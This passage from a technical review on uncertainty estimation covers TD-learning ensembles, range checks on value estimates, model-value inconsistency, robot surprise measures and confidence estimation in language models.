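The cosine priors were clearly better at flagging unfamiliar inputs, but the plain ensemble best indicated how large an error would be. A designer might therefore choose the cosine priors to detect new situations and the plain ensemble to rank predictions by their likely error.

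### When a random prior leaks into the learning target

Randomised priors cause a further problem in TD learning, because the random function affects both estimates in the TD error. The trainable part has to learn from an altered reward:

altered reward = r + γg(s′) − g(s)

Here r is the reward for the step from state s to state s′. Suppose one network's random function is 3 in state A and −4 in state B. The step from A to B has a reward of 0, but with γ = 0.9 the trainable part has to fit a reward of 0 + 0.9 × (−4) − 3 = −6.6. Each network has a different set of these false rewards, and TD learning spreads the resulting errors from state to state.

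Diaz-Bone and colleagues separate the signals by dividing the trainable part into three components:

1. A base network learns the value from the real rewards alone.
2. A corrector learns to output −g in the states that the agent visits.
3. A third network predicts the discounted sum of whatever the corrector will leave uncancelled in later states.

The remainder, g plus the corrector's output, is close to zero in familiar states and can be large in unfamiliar ones. Suppose A is familiar but leads to an unfamiliar state C, where the remainder is +4 for one network and −4 for another. With a discount factor of 0.9, the two networks' values for A differ from the base value by +3.6 and −3.6. Their variance is 16 at C and 12.96 at A, which is 0.81 times as large. Ignorance about C therefore adds to the variance at A, scaled by the square of the discount factor, just as noise does in the variance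 recursion.

To test the method, they took a partly trained policy for a simulated cart that swings up a pole, and kept it fixed while the ensemble learned the policy's values. They estimated how often the policy visited different states, and labelled the most visited third of their test states familiar and the least visited third unfamiliar. They ran the policy repeatedly to get reference values. With ordinary TD learning, the ensemble's uncertainty was nearly the same everywhere. The separated version was less uncertain in familiar states and stayed uncertain in unfamiliar ones. For every length scale they tried, it was better than ordinary TD learning at detecting unfamiliar states and tracking the value error. Its values were also closer to the reference.

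The gain was less consistent for a simulated running robot with more joints, where the separated version did better on both measures only at length scales of 2.5 and above. Ordinary TD learning greatly overestimated the value of the starting state, especially when the random functions changed quickly. The length scale also matters for exploration. A maze needed a short one and the running robot a long one, so a designer has to tune it for each task.

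Even on the cart, both versions predicted some unfamiliar states poorly. The separated version's uncertainty was high there, but the true value could still fall outside the range suggested by the ensemble's spread. The ensemble's disagreement therefore indicates a lack of experience more reliably than it indicates how wrong a prediction is.

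## Checking whether a predicted value is plausible

A prediction can be suspicious because of its size alone. If a motor never draws more than 4 amps, an agent can reject a forecast of 10 amps for the next reading without any record of errors or visits. Sherstan describes this as a sanity check, in which a prediction deserves less trust the further it falls outside the normal range of its target. An agent that has learned a model of its world can also check a prediction by calculating the same value in several ways and seeing whether the results agree.

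### Hard limits and observed ranges

If a cumulant always lies between a minimum and a maximum, its return has hard limits, which are those two values divided by 1 − γ. A GVF predicts the average return, which must lie within the same limits. For a motor that draws 0 to 4 amps, with γ = 0.9, the limits are 0 and 40. For rewards between −1 and 1, with γ = 0.99, the limits are −100 and 100, because 1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + … = 100. At γ = 0.999 they widen to −1,000 and 1,000, so the check gets weaker as predictions extend further ahead.

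Most predictions never come near their hard limit. An agent can set narrower limits from the returns it has observed over all time, over the last hour, or in states like the current one. Suppose the motor's return is about 20 on flat floor and about 35 on a long ramp, and the robot has spent the last hour on the flat. The table shows whether a prediction of 35 falls within each range.

| Range | Limits | 35 on the ramp (correct) | 35 on the flat (wrong) |
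|---|---|---|---|
| Hard limit | 0 to 40 | Passes | Passes |
| All time | 18 to 36 | Passes | Passes |
| Last hour | 18 to 22 | Fails | Fails |
| This kind of state | 33 to 36 on the ramp, 18 to 22 on the flat | Passes | Fails |

Only the range for the present kind of state gives the correct result in both cases. Whichever range the agent uses, it must build that range from observed returns rather than its own past predictions, because inflated predictions would widen the range and become harder to detect.

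### The limit of 100 in Atari games

van Hasselt, Doron and colleagues (2018), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning and the Deadly Triad*, used the hard limit to find out how often value estimates become impossible. They trained variants of the deep Q-network, a neural network that estimates the return from each available action, on 57 Atari games. They clipped all rewards to between −1 and 1 and set γ to 0.99, so any estimate beyond 100 in size had to be wrong. For each game they tried 336 settings, with three runs of about 20 million frames each, and tracked the largest estimate.

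The "triad" in the title consists of learning from one's own estimates, learning off-policy, and using features that several states share. A two-state example shows how combining them can make value estimates grow without limit. The first state leads to the second, and all rewards are 0. The estimates for the two states are w and 2w, where w is a single learned weight, so the correct w is 0. If the agent updates only the first state, its target is γ × 2w, which is larger than any positive w when γ is above one half. Each update then raises w towards the target, which raises the target too. With γ = 0.99, a step size of 0.1 and a starting weight of 1, w grows by 9.8% per update and reaches about 107 after 50 updates.

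Plain Q-learning's estimates exceeded the limit of 100 in 61% of the Atari runs. Its target includes the highest estimate among the next actions, and the highest of several noisy estimates tends to be too high. If two actions are both worth 10 and each estimate is 8 or 12 with equal chance, the higher one averages 11. Inverse double Q-learning, a variant, reduces this bias by using an older copy of the network to choose the action and the current network to estimate its value. Its estimates exceeded the limit in 33% of runs. The two variants that took the value from the older copy were the most stable.

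Other settings also affected how often runs produced impossible values. With Q-learning, 94% of runs did so when the target used one real reward before switching to an estimate, but only 21% did when it used ten. Replaying surprising experiences more heavily raised the share of such runs from 52% to 77%.

Estimates often exceeded a million, but they typically fell back below 100 later, and none grew without bound. An estimate above 100 is therefore good evidence that the agent's current estimates are wrong, but it does not mean that the agent will never learn good ones. Passing the check is weaker evidence that an estimate is accurate. Realistic values in these games are usually far below 100, so many estimates that passed may also have been much too high.

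### Implausible values and poor play

van Hasselt and colleagues compared each setting's largest estimates with its game scores, taking the median over the 57 games. Settings that stayed within the limit more often played well, and those that broke it tended to play worse. Part of this link may come from the settings themselves. Using ten real rewards, for example, both reduced impossible values and improved play. Network size showed the opposite pattern, since larger networks had the best scores but, with plain Q-learning, also the most impossible values.

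Some Q-learning runs played reasonably well with estimates around 1,000. The researchers attribute this to estimates that were too high but still ranked the actions in roughly the right order. *ADDQ* (2025) similarly points out that adding the same amount to every action value does not change which action is best. If two actions are worth 50 and 40 and the agent estimates 1,050 and 1,040, it still chooses the better one, but 1,050 is a badly misleading forecast of the return. A failed range check is therefore a stronger reason to distrust the predicted value than to distrust the action.

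### Wrong values inside the limit

The range check misses wrong values that fall inside the range, and some kinds of inflation can never push an estimate outside it. *Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics* (2026) analyses what happens when an agent replays one experience repeatedly and its network gives nearly the same estimate to the next state. Each replay then sets the estimate Q to roughly r + γQ, where r is the reward, and Q approaches r/(1 − γ). With r = 0.5 and γ = 0.99, it approaches 50. If no further reward follows, the true value is 0.5, so the estimate is 100 times the true value but only half the permitted maximum.

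Tracking how fast value estimates grow can give an earlier warning than a fixed limit. Bu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Rank Collapse Is Recoverable, Growing |Q| Is Not*, trained simulated robots with unusually large networks and four learning updates per step, which made runaway values common. An automatic guard stopped a run if the average size of its value estimates passed a million or its training loss passed 100 million. The loss limit almost always triggered first, when the estimates were around 100,000.

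The researchers measured how much the estimates grew between steps 5,000 and 15,000 of runs that could last 80,000 steps. In 78% of comparable pairs of runs on one robot, Walker2d, and 98% on another, Ant, the guard stopped the run with the faster early growth first. In the Walker2d runs that the guard later stopped, the estimates still had to grow by a median factor of 122 after step 15,000. The size of the estimates at step 15,000 predicted the stops about as well as their growth rate did, because the estimates had started at similar levels in all the runs.

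On Walker2d, a rule that ended fast-growing runs early caught 22 of the 31 runs that the guard would have stopped. It saved 9.9% of the computation but ended six other runs by mistake. The rule needs a new threshold for each training set-up, and its forecasts were no better than chance with a different learning algorithm. The guard also missed a failure on a third robot, where one run's estimates passed 1,000 and its return fell below half its best.

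### Building the limit into the predictor

A designer can also use the range to prevent impossible values. *Double Horizon Model-Based Policy Optimization* (2025) estimates the limits from observed rewards and clips the values in its learning targets to those limits. It ignores rare extreme rewards, because a single one could make the limits too wide to be useful. For the motor, one faulty reading of 400 amps would otherwise raise the upper limit from 40 to 4,000. The method updates its limits with a moving average, so they can follow gradual changes in the rewards.

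The method uses the network's unclipped output when training the policy. If the limit were 100, clipping would turn raw outputs of 130 and 170 both into 100, leaving no gradient to pull them back into range.

Qi, Zhou and Lee (2026), in *Best Practice Critic Optimization*, apply a smoother limit to language models. During training, a second network called the critic reads a partly written answer and predicts its final reward, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A standard critic can output any number. Qi and colleagues pass its raw output z through a curve:

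V = ½ + arctan(z)/π

The bounded critic converts a raw output of 0 to 0.5, 1 to 0.75 and 10 to 0.97, and no finite output reaches 0 or 1. In a test on 1,460 mathematics problems that the model could already solve, with a setting that made training sensitive to the critic's errors, the standard critic predicted values outside the range from 0 to 1 and training was unstable. With the bounded critic, the model approached a perfect reward. With about 40,300 problems, removing the bound slowed learning and lowered the model's score on a mathematics competition.

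Building the limit into the critic makes the range check useless as a warning, because every prediction then passes, however poor. The critic could predict 0.9 for every unfinished answer, including the hopeless ones. If the designer uses clipping, they can keep the warning by recording the raw output before clipping it and checking that value.

### Calculating one value by several routes

Filos, Vértes and colleagues (2022), in *Model-Value Inconsistency as a Signal for Epistemic Uncertainty*, propose a check that can catch some wrong values inside the range. It requires a learned model, which predicts the next state and reward. The agent can read the value of a state s directly from its value function V. It can also imagine k steps with the model, add up the imagined rewards, and use V only for what comes after:

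Vₖ(s) = C₁ + γC₂ + … + γᵏ⁻¹Cₖ + γᵏV(sₖ)

Here the rewards C and the state sₖ come from the model. If the model and V are both exactly right, every k gives the same estimate. The model-value inconsistency is the standard deviation of these estimates across several values of k.

Suppose V gives 20 for the robot's present state and γ = 0.9. The model predicts a reading of 3 amps at each of the next two steps, and V gives 25 and then 30 for the predicted states. The three routes give estimates of 20, 3 + 0.9 × 25 = 25.5, and 3 + 0.9 × 3 + 0.81 × 30 = 30. Their standard deviation is about 4.1. All three are inside the motor's hard limits of 0 and 40, so the range check would not have detected the disagreement.

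Longer routes can also expose a wrong estimate that barely shows in the one-step error. If the steady motor's true return is 20 and the agent estimates 25 everywhere, an accurate model gives 24.5 after one imagined step but 20.6 after twenty.

Unlike an ensemble, the method needs no additional networks, and the agent can run it before acting. However, a poor model can produce a large spread even when the value function V is exactly right, so the spread does not show which of the two is wrong.

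### Results on unseen levels

Filos and colleagues first used a grid of 25 cells and removed all data about one corner. The inconsistency was higher in that corner than in the cells the agent had visited. An ensemble gave a similar result.

They then trained agents on five video games whose levels a program generates, varying how many levels each agent saw. After 100 million frames, they measured the inconsistency over five imagined steps. It was low on the training levels, however many there were, and higher on unseen levels. Agents that had trained on more levels had lower inconsistency on the unseen ones and played them better. One would expect this pattern from a measure of ignorance. However, the comparison averages over sets of levels, so it does not show how well the measure identifies individual bad predictions.

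The agents in this test also had randomised priors in their value and reward predictions, so the result does not show that an unmodified agent would give equally clear warnings.

The measure also helped with exploration. In one test, a simulated walking robot received a reward only when it walked fairly well. The standard agent scored 570 out of 1,000. An agent that averaged the routes scored 690, and one that also sought out states with high inconsistency scored 1,000. An ensemble of value functions scored 980. Each figure is an average of only three runs.

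### When the routes agree on a wrong answer

The routes can agree and still be wrong, because the model and the value function can contain the same mistake. Suppose wear has raised the motor's steady draw from 2 amps to 3, but the agent learned both the model and the value function from data collected before the change. Every route gives 20, which passes the range check, although the true return is now 30. The first real reading would reveal the mistake by producing a TD error of 3 + 0.9 × 20 − 20 = 1.

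The risk is greater when an agent learns its value function only from imagined experience, as the walking robot's agent did. Such training pushes the value function to agree with the model, whether or not the model is right. Qi and colleagues found a similar problem when they trained a critic on targets that contained its own earlier predictions. The critic soon matched these targets almost perfectly, but training remained unstable.

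The routes can also disagree for a harmless reason. *EfficientTDMPC* (Evers, Meo and colleagues, 2026) averages value estimates over different numbers of imagined steps to help a robot plan. The paper points out that these estimates do not all measure the same thing if a planner chooses the imagined actions. The one-step estimate is the value of taking one planned action and then following the robot's usual policy, while the five-step estimate is the value of taking five planned actions first. If the plan is better than the usual policy, the estimates should differ. To measure uncertainty, the method uses the spread across an explicit ensemble instead of the disagreement between these estimates.

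Ruan, Hsiao and colleagues (2026), in *Is the Future Compatible?*, studied two robot systems that predict future camera images along with their actions, and scored how closely each predicted scene matched the real one after the robot had acted. This score distinguished successful attempts from failed ones with an AUROC of 0.77 for one system and 0.88 for the other. These figures cover only tasks in which successful attempts had a better average match than failed ones.

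In other tasks, such as turning on a tap, failed attempts could match better than successful ones because the robot had stalled and a still scene is easy to predict. Ruan and colleagues found that the scene changed unusually little in these misleading cases, so a monitor could check for movement before treating a close match as a good sign.

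## Several measures used together: tests in simulation and on robot arms

Many certainty measures, such as prediction errors and visit counts, are easier to interpret together. Sherstan tried several measures side by side on a simulated robot and two robot arms.

### Wall colours in a grid world

The simulated robot moves in a three-by-three grid with a coloured wall on each side. It sees a wall's colour only when it bumps into it. From every cell it predicts the hue, a number from 0 to 360, that it would see if it kept moving up, down, left or right until it hit a wall. Each prediction is a GVF. The cumulant is 0 until the bump and then equals the hue, and the discount is 1 until the bump and then 0, so the return is the hue of the wall.

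The upper wall changes hue a great deal from step to step, and the others change little or not at all. The robot wanders at random but tends to go up and left. For every cell and direction it keeps a visit measure, which starts at 0, and an expected squared TD error, which starts high. The table shows how the two combine:

| Prediction | Visits | Expected error | Sensible response |
|---|---|---|---|
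| Left, from the upper-left corner | Many | Low | Rely on it |
| Up, from the upper-left corner | Many | High | Don't rely on it, and don't expect more visits to help |
| Right, from the lower-right corner | Few | Still near its high starting value | Don't rely on it yet, but more visits may help |

Sherstan and colleagues use the upward prediction to argue for several measures, because a robot that looked only at its visit count would wrongly trust that prediction. The argument for adding the count to the expected error is weaker, because a robot that looked only at the expected error would already trust the right prediction and distrust the other two. The count shows why the error is high, which matters when the robot decides where to explore next.

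Even together, the visit count and the expected one-step error can mislead a robot that stands further from the wall, because the one-step error leaves out noise from later steps. After enough visits to the bottom row, the robot would have a high count and a low expected error for its upward prediction, although the upper wall's hue is as hard to predict from there as from the top row. The variance of the return would show that the hue is hard to predict.

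The robot had no task to perform. Sherstan only asks the reader to suppose that it has one that depends on predicting hue.

### A choice point on the Bento Arm

In the next test, a user steered the shoulder and elbow of a robot arm called the Bento Arm with a joystick. The user followed a circuit of waypoints on a screen. At one waypoint, called the split, the circuit continued either left or right. The user always went left for about the first 4,200 steps (140 seconds at 30 steps per second) and chose freely after that.

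One GVF predicted the shoulder's position about a second ahead (γ = 0.967). Its inputs were the angles of the two joints and a fading record of each, which covered the arm's recent path but not the user's intentions. The user's choice of direction was therefore noise to the agent, even though the user knew which way the arm would go.

While the user always went left, the predictions were accurate and the expected error was low. Once the free choices began, the agent soon learned to predict the right-hand path as well, but the split remained a problem. The signals behaved as follows:

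- **Predicted position:** it stayed near the middle as the arm approached the split, with a slight lean towards the side the user had chosen last time. It followed the shoulder only after the shoulder had started to move.
- **Expected squared error:** it rose before the arm reached the split and stayed high around it.
- **A prediction of that expected error:** it rose earlier still.
- **Visit measure:** it was lower on the right-hand path, where the agent had less experience.
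- **Unexpected demon error (UDE), the measure of surprise:** it spiked each time the shoulder began to move left or right from the split.

The expected error could rise before the choice because, unlike UDE, it depends on the arm's position. The coarse features may also explain some of the early warning, since neighbouring arm positions shared many features and therefore much of their error estimate.

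Sherstan suggests that an arm could use a forecast of surprise to recognise that a decision point is near and prompt the user, but did not test this in the experiment. The experiment also had no warning threshold or count of false alarms, and it covered only one split, whose position Sherstan knew in advance.

### Surprise on the Modular Prosthetic Limb

The Modular Prosthetic Limb is an artificial arm that can move in 17 independent ways. It sends its sensor readings in packets of 3,520 bits, which hold 27 readings each of position, velocity, load and temperature, plus a header and a checksum. The agent predicted every bit separately. Sherstan could therefore study a wide range of signals, since some bits never change, some change only when the arm moves, and others change at random.

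The arm held a resting position for two minutes, and then the experimenter pushed it 21 times, about once a minute. The recording lasted about 20 minutes, or 5,217 steps. One set of GVFs predicted each bit one step ahead, and the agent computed a UDE from each GVF's errors, with β = 0.001. Another set of GVFs predicted each UDE with γ = 0.999, a horizon of about 1,000 steps, or four minutes.

UDE was high while the agent was first learning the resting arm's signals, then fell, and rose again when the experimenter pushed the arm. It also distinguished a push from ordinary noise. Some velocity bits flickered regularly, but in a close-up of the recording their UDE rose clearly only during a push near step 4,090. UDE sometimes rose more than once after a push. After another push, the UDE of some load bits rose near step 4,310, tapered off, and rose again near step 4,460 when their errors turned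 negative.

Predicted surprise stayed low until the first push. It then rose and stayed high for the bits that responded to every push, but rose a little and slowly decayed for bits whose UDE spiked only briefly. It therefore distinguished the parts of the sensor stream where surprises kept recurring from those with isolated surprises, which it filtered out.

It did not indicate when the next push would come, and it hardly could have with this discount. Suppose each push produces one unit of surprise and the pushes are 260 steps (about a minute) apart. The correct prediction is then 4.4 just before a push and 3.4 just after it, so even a perfect predictor's output would rise and fall only gently. Sherstan reports that the predictions depended very little on the arm's state. Sherstan hopes that robots could avoid damage by predicting surprise, but this would require predictions that depend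 on the robot's state.

These three tests show that the certainty measures contain information that is not directly available in the sensor readings. They do not show whether the measures help an agent choose better actions, because no agent used them to choose an action. Sherstan presents that benefit as speculation. An accurate forecast of a push would have little value to an arm that can do nothing about it, which is an example of the difference between accuracy and usefulness that Kearney and colleagues describe.

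### Choosing what to practise

In *Adapting Behavior via Intrinsic Reward*, Linke, Ady and colleagues (2019) let internal signals control an agent's behaviour. The agent has several quantities to predict but can practise only one at each step. It picks a quantity, observes one sample, and moves its estimate towards that sample. It then receives an internal signal as its reward, and a simple learning rule makes it more likely to pick well-rewarded quantities again. The researchers scored the agent by its average error over all the quantities, an error the agent never observes. They compared 14 signals, running more than 50,000 combinations of signals and settings 200 times each.

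The simplest problem has four targets. One is constant, two are noisy with a fixed mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and the fourth drifts by a random amount at every step. A sensible agent would practise the constant target briefly and the noisy ones for longer, until it had learned their means. It would then spend most of its time on the drifting target, because what it learns there keeps going out of date.

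Most of the signals reward one of three things:

| What earns a reward | Example | How it can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Surprise | The squared error | A noisy target keeps producing errors after the agent has learned its mean |
| Learning progress | The change in average squared error between two periods | A drifting target produces a steady error if the agent keeps up with it, so practice earns nothing |
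| Amount of learning | The change in the estimate, or weight change | A noisy target keeps moving the estimate if the learner follows every sample |

In this test, whether learning progress solved the noisy-TV problem depended heavily on the settings. It should work because the error on a random signal eventually stops falling, but when all predictors shared one fixed step size, the progress signal produced the right behaviour with only one of twelve choices of the two periods. It also favoured the drifting target only when the predictors learned slowly. When they learned quickly, the agent practised all four targets about equally.

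Researchers still use the idea in settings where the agent's skill can keep improving. For example, *MAGELLAN* (2025) describes a language-model agent that estimates its own learning progress and uses the estimates to choose among many goals expressed in language.

### Why each predictor needs its own step size

Weight change is the simplest of the 14 signals. It equals the step size times the size of the error, α|δ|, and has no settings of its own. With a fixed step size, it drew the agent to the noisy targets, but it worked well once each predictor adjusted its own step size with Autostep. Autostep lowers the step size when the errors keep changing sign, as does the rule that Kearney and colleagues used to judge features.

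A calculation shows why this matters. It uses the variances from Linke and colleagues, 1 for the noise and 0.1 for each step of drift, and assumes that the agent samples the target at every step. The smaller step size, 0.01, illustrates how far Autostep might lower it, and the larger, 0.5, is the maximum that the algorithm allows.

| Target | Step size | Average size of error | Average weight change |
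|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy, fixed step size | 0.25 | 0.85 | 0.21 |
| Drifting, fixed step size | 0.25 | 0.38 | 0.10 |
| Noisy, own step size | 0.01 | 0.80 | 0.008 |
| Drifting, own step size | 0.5 | 0.29 | 0.15 |

With the fixed step size, the noisy target yields about twice as much reward as the drifting one, although the agent has nothing left to learn from it. With separate step sizes, the drifting target yields about 18 times as much as the noisy one. The errors hardly change, but the predictor no longer moves its estimate in response to noise. The constant target soon yields no reward in either case, because its error falls to zero.

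There is also a theoretical reason to expect this. If a learner represents its belief about a weight as a bell curve with fixed variance σ², the standard measure of how far a sample changes that belief is (change in weight)²/(2σ²). The average of this measure over possible samples is the information gain. Weight change is therefore a rough guide to information gain if the learner responds sensibly to evidence, but a learner with a fixed step size doesn't respond this way.

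In the four-target problem with Autostep, the average error was 0.108 with weight change as the signal, 0.109 with UDE, 0.124 with learning progress and 0.292 with squared error. The signals differed more clearly on a harder problem with eight targets, including one that stayed still for long periods and then jumped. Weight change gave the lowest error there and clearly beat practising every target equally. The variance of the prediction and an approximate version of Bayesian surprise both led the agent to practise the jumping target almost all the time, and both did worse than equal practice.

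A sensible pattern of practice did not guarantee accurate predictions. In a version of the four-target problem where the targets swapped roles partway through and the step size was fixed, UDE produced the most sensible pattern when the predictors learned very slowly, with an average error of 1.376. With a step size of 0.25, the pattern looked worse, but the average error fell to 0.313.

Linke and colleagues conclude that designers should improve the learners and keep the signals simple. Their result also fits the case for combining measures, because weight change combines the error, which shows how far the prediction missed, with the step size, which reflects whether errors of this kind have led to lasting corrections. But the study has only one state and independent targets, and it uses each signal alone as a reward. It does not test what happens when an agent receives several such signals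 as inputs.

### Uncertainty as an input

In 2020 Sherstan found no earlier work that included such measures in the agent's state representation. *Towards Generalizable Safety in Crowd Navigation via Conformal Uncertainty Handling* (Yao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) now provides a fairly direct test. In it, a robot was trained to move through a crowd of 20 pedestrians in a simulated area of 12 by 12 metres. The robot predicts where each pedestrian will be over the next few steps and keeps an estimate of how far off those predictions tend to be.

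The robot learns this estimate from its recent errors. Suppose the designer wants a circle around each predicted position to contain the pedestrian 90% of the time. If the pedestrian is outside the circle, the robot widens it by, say, 4.5 centimetres. Otherwise, the robot shrinks it by 0.5 centimetres. These changes balance out when the pedestrian is outside the circle one time in ten. The robot runs several such estimators at different speeds and gives more weight to those that have worked best.

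Yao and colleagues compared three versions of the robot with the same network structure. One received only the predictions, and another also received their uncertainty. The full version received both, and during training it had a limit on how far it could intrude into the pedestrians' current and predicted space, with a wider margin where predictions were less certain. The table gives the percentage of trips on which each version reached its goal.

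| Test | Predictions alone | With uncertainty as an input | With the input and the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same conditions as in training | 92.67 | 94.08 | 96.93 |
| One pedestrian in five may move at twice the robot's top speed | 74.19 | 76.96 | 87.17 |
| Pedestrians follow different rules of movement | 95.68 | 97.41 | 98.96 |
| Pedestrians walk in groups | 71.07 | 83.12 | 94.13 |

The input raised the average success rate in all four tests, most of all when pedestrians walked in groups. But each figure is an average of only three training runs, and in the first two tests the success rates of those runs differed by about as much as the input raised the average, or more. Adding the limit raised the success rate by a similar or larger amount, but made trips slower. Under training conditions, the full version's trips took 36% longer than those of the robot with predictions alone, and its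 paths were 25% longer.

Grabowsky, Mütze and colleagues (2025) obtained a less encouraging result in *Does Knowledge About Perceptual Uncertainty Help an Agent in Automated Driving?* Their simulated car had to drive 150 metres along a straight road without hitting the slower traffic ahead. The researchers sometimes deleted other vehicles from the car's view. One agent, trained with these deletions but not warned of them, learned to drive defensively all the time. Another trained with the same deletions but received a label identifying the current type. It braked less often, followed more closely when its view was correct, and dropped back when a vehicle ahead was missing from its view.

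The informed agent adapted its driving, but it finished only a third of its trips when the deletions varied. It also covered slightly less distance on these trips than the uninformed agent, so the label did not clearly make it safer. The label was exact and came from the simulator, whereas a real car would have to estimate its own uncertainty. The label also identified which vehicles were missing from the view, which is more information than a measure of uncertainty provides.

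### Where the five conjectures stand

The best direct support is for the first conjecture, that an agent's state representation improves when it includes signals about its own learning and experience. In the crowd-navigation comparison, only the input changes, and the agent succeeds more often in every test. The driving study shows that an agent can learn to respond to such an input without becoming good at its task.

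The second conjecture adds predictions of those signals. On the Bento Arm, a prediction of the expected error gave earlier warning than the expected error alone, so such predictions can add information. None of these studies gave these predictions to an agent that had to make decisions, so their effect on reward or safety is unknown.

The third conjecture, that certainty measures help an agent estimate how likely its choice is to be right, is also untested here. A test would have to compare the agent's stated confidence in its actions with how often they were right. The crowd robot's circles are the closest to this, but they concern where a pedestrian will be, not whether the robot has chosen the right route.

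There is more evidence for the fourth conjecture, that certainty measures let an agent work out when and how to use a prediction. *SEVI* (2026) describes a robot that predicts the risk of each action and estimates how well its data support that prediction. A filter intervenes when the predicted risk is high or the support is weak. Compared with a filter that used predicted risk alone, this filter raised the success rate by 4 percentage points in a block-plucking task and 17 points in a USB-plugging task. Unsafe events fell by 34.2% and 53.1%, respectively.

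Other methods build the same idea into the agent's objective or the rule for when it may act. In *EUBRL* (2025), an uncertain agent gives less weight to its estimates of reward and more to exploring, and the balance shifts back as evidence accumulates. *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (2026) describes an agent that hands control to a trusted mentor when its uncertainty makes it risky to pursue reward. The paper proves that the agent's average performance approaches that of its best mentor, and that the agent's own policy will not cause any sufficiently simple kind of event before a mentor has. Both proofs concern an idealised agent, and a version that a computer could run remains future work. In all three cases, the designers also decided how uncertainty should affect behaviour, whereas Sherstan hoped an agent would learn this for itself.

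The fifth conjecture is that using several certainty measures improves decisions and learning more than using one. The grid world illustrates the idea. In *SEVI*, the filter that combined predicted risk with an uncertainty estimate also did better than a filter that used uncertainty alone. This shows the value of pairing a prediction with one measure of its reliability, but it doesn't confirm the conjecture, because predicted risk is a prediction about the world and only the uncertainty estimate is a certainty measure. Testing the conjecture would require training the same agent with no certainty measures, with one, and with several, and comparing how well it performs.

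## How language models estimate whether their answers are right

A robot that predicts its motor current can compare the prediction with the reading a moment later. A deployed language model usually gets no such record. It answers a question, the conversation ends, and nobody tells it whether the answer was right, so measures built on recent errors, such as U and UDE, have nothing to work with. Confidence has to come from somewhere else, and researchers use five main sources:

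| Source of confidence | What it requires | What comes out |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the answer's words | Access to the model's output probabilities | The probability of that wording |
| The model's verdict on its own answer | A second query and the output probabilities | The probability of "true" |
| Agreement among repeated answers | Several answers to the same question | How far their meanings vary |
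| A number stated in words | One query | A percentage |
| Internal activations | Access to the model's internals and answers already marked right or wrong | A classifier's score |

### The probability of the answer's words

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and it gives every possible next token a probability. In a multiple-choice test, the probability of the letter it picks can serve as its confidence. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, found that these probabilities matched accuracy well for a model with 52 billion parameters, and that larger models were generally better calibrated. Calibration depended heavily on the format of the question. The model had to see the lettered options before choosing, and replacing the last option with "none of the above" reduced both accuracy and calibration because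 the model was biased against picking it.

Free-form answers are harder to score because the same fact can be worded in many ways. Suppose a model gives a probability of 0.5 to "Washington" and 0.4 to "George Washington". The most likely wording gets only 0.5, although the two wordings name the same person and have a combined probability of 0.9. Length also lowers an answer's probability. A ten-token answer in which every token has a probability of 0.9 has a total probability of 0.35, so researchers often average over the tokens instead.

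Kissling, Merdjanovska and Akbik (2026), in *Self-Aware Knowledge Probing*, avoided the wording problem by giving each model a fixed list of candidate answers. When the question is where Balach Marri died, for example, the model computes the probability of the full statement with each country filled in, and the researchers rescale these probabilities to add up to 1. For most models, the largest share was too high to use as the confidence. Subtracting the second-largest share helped, so that shares of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 give a confidence of 0.3. Asking with five different wordings also helped. In that method, the shares from the wordings that lead to the final answer are added and divided by five, so if three wordings lead to it with shares of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, the confidence is 2.4/5 = 0.48. The table gives the calibration error for four of the 25 models.

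| Model | Largest share | Gap to the second | Average over five wordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.086 | 0.040 | 0.048 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.114 | 0.047 | 0.034 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.193 | 0.117 | 0.053 |
| RoBERTa-large | 0.441 | 0.291 | 0.144 |

RoBERTa belongs to an older type of model that learns by filling in hidden words, and every model of that type was badly overconfident. Averaging over five wordings gave the best Brier score for all 25 models, but the comparison is not fully equal because that method also uses its own rule to choose the final answer.

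### The model's verdict on its own answer

A model can also judge an answer after producing it. Kadavath and colleagues put the question and the proposed answer into a new prompt and asked the model whether the answer was (A) true or (B) false. The probability the model assigns to "(A)" is its confidence in the answer, called P(True). Because the judgement concerns the answer's content, this confidence is not split among the different ways of wording the same answer.

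Without examples in the prompt, P(True) was poorly calibrated and usually lay near 50%. Twenty worked examples improved the calibration. Showing the model five of its own attempts first also helped, a good deal with short answers and less with long ones such as computer programs. For instance, when the model had to judge "James Monroe" as the third US president, the prompt showed that it had also proposed Thomas Jefferson twice, John Adams and George Washington.

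The weakness of self-evaluation is that a model has to detect its mistakes using the same knowledge that produced them. Models of every size were better at telling right answers from wrong ones when the answers came from smaller models, whose mistakes are presumably cruder.

Kadavath and colleagues also trained a model to estimate, before it answers, the probability that it knows the answer, which they call P(IK). They had the model answer each trivia question 30 times. If 20 answers were right, the training data contained 20 copies of the question labelled "I know" and 10 labelled "I don't know". P(IK) is similar to the expected error U that Sherstan's agents learn for each state, except that developers collect the record of errors before deployment. The table shows how well P(IK) separated questions the model could usually answer from those it could not.

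| Test questions | AUROC after training on trivia only | AUROC after training on the first four kinds |
|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.864 | 0.873 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.987 |
| Story completion | 0.606 | 0.853 |
| Python functions | 0.687 | 0.881 |
| School mathematics problems | 0.624 | 0.752 |

The estimate generalized only partly to new kinds of question, and its calibration generalized less well. On story completion, the model trained on trivia gave low estimates to nearly everything. Its Brier score was 0.431, worse than the 0.25 it would have scored by answering 50% every time. More encouragingly, the estimate rose when the prompt included a document containing the answer, or a hint towards it, although the training had included neither.

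### Agreement among repeated answers

If a model is guessing, it will often guess differently the next time. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, turned this into a measure that ignores wording. The method has three steps:

1. Sample about ten answers to the same question.
2. Put two answers in the same group if each implies the other, as judged by a language model or a smaller tool built for the purpose.
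3. Compute the entropy over the groups.

Suppose a model is asked ten times which protein a cancer drug targets, and it names one variant in seven answers and another in three. The semantic entropy is 0.88 bits. If ten answers all say "Paris", each worded differently, they form one group because they mean the same thing, and the semantic entropy is 0. The entropy over exact wordings would be 3.3 bits. The full method also weights the groups by the probabilities of the answers, but a version that only counts answers worked about as well and doesn't require access to the model's probabilities.

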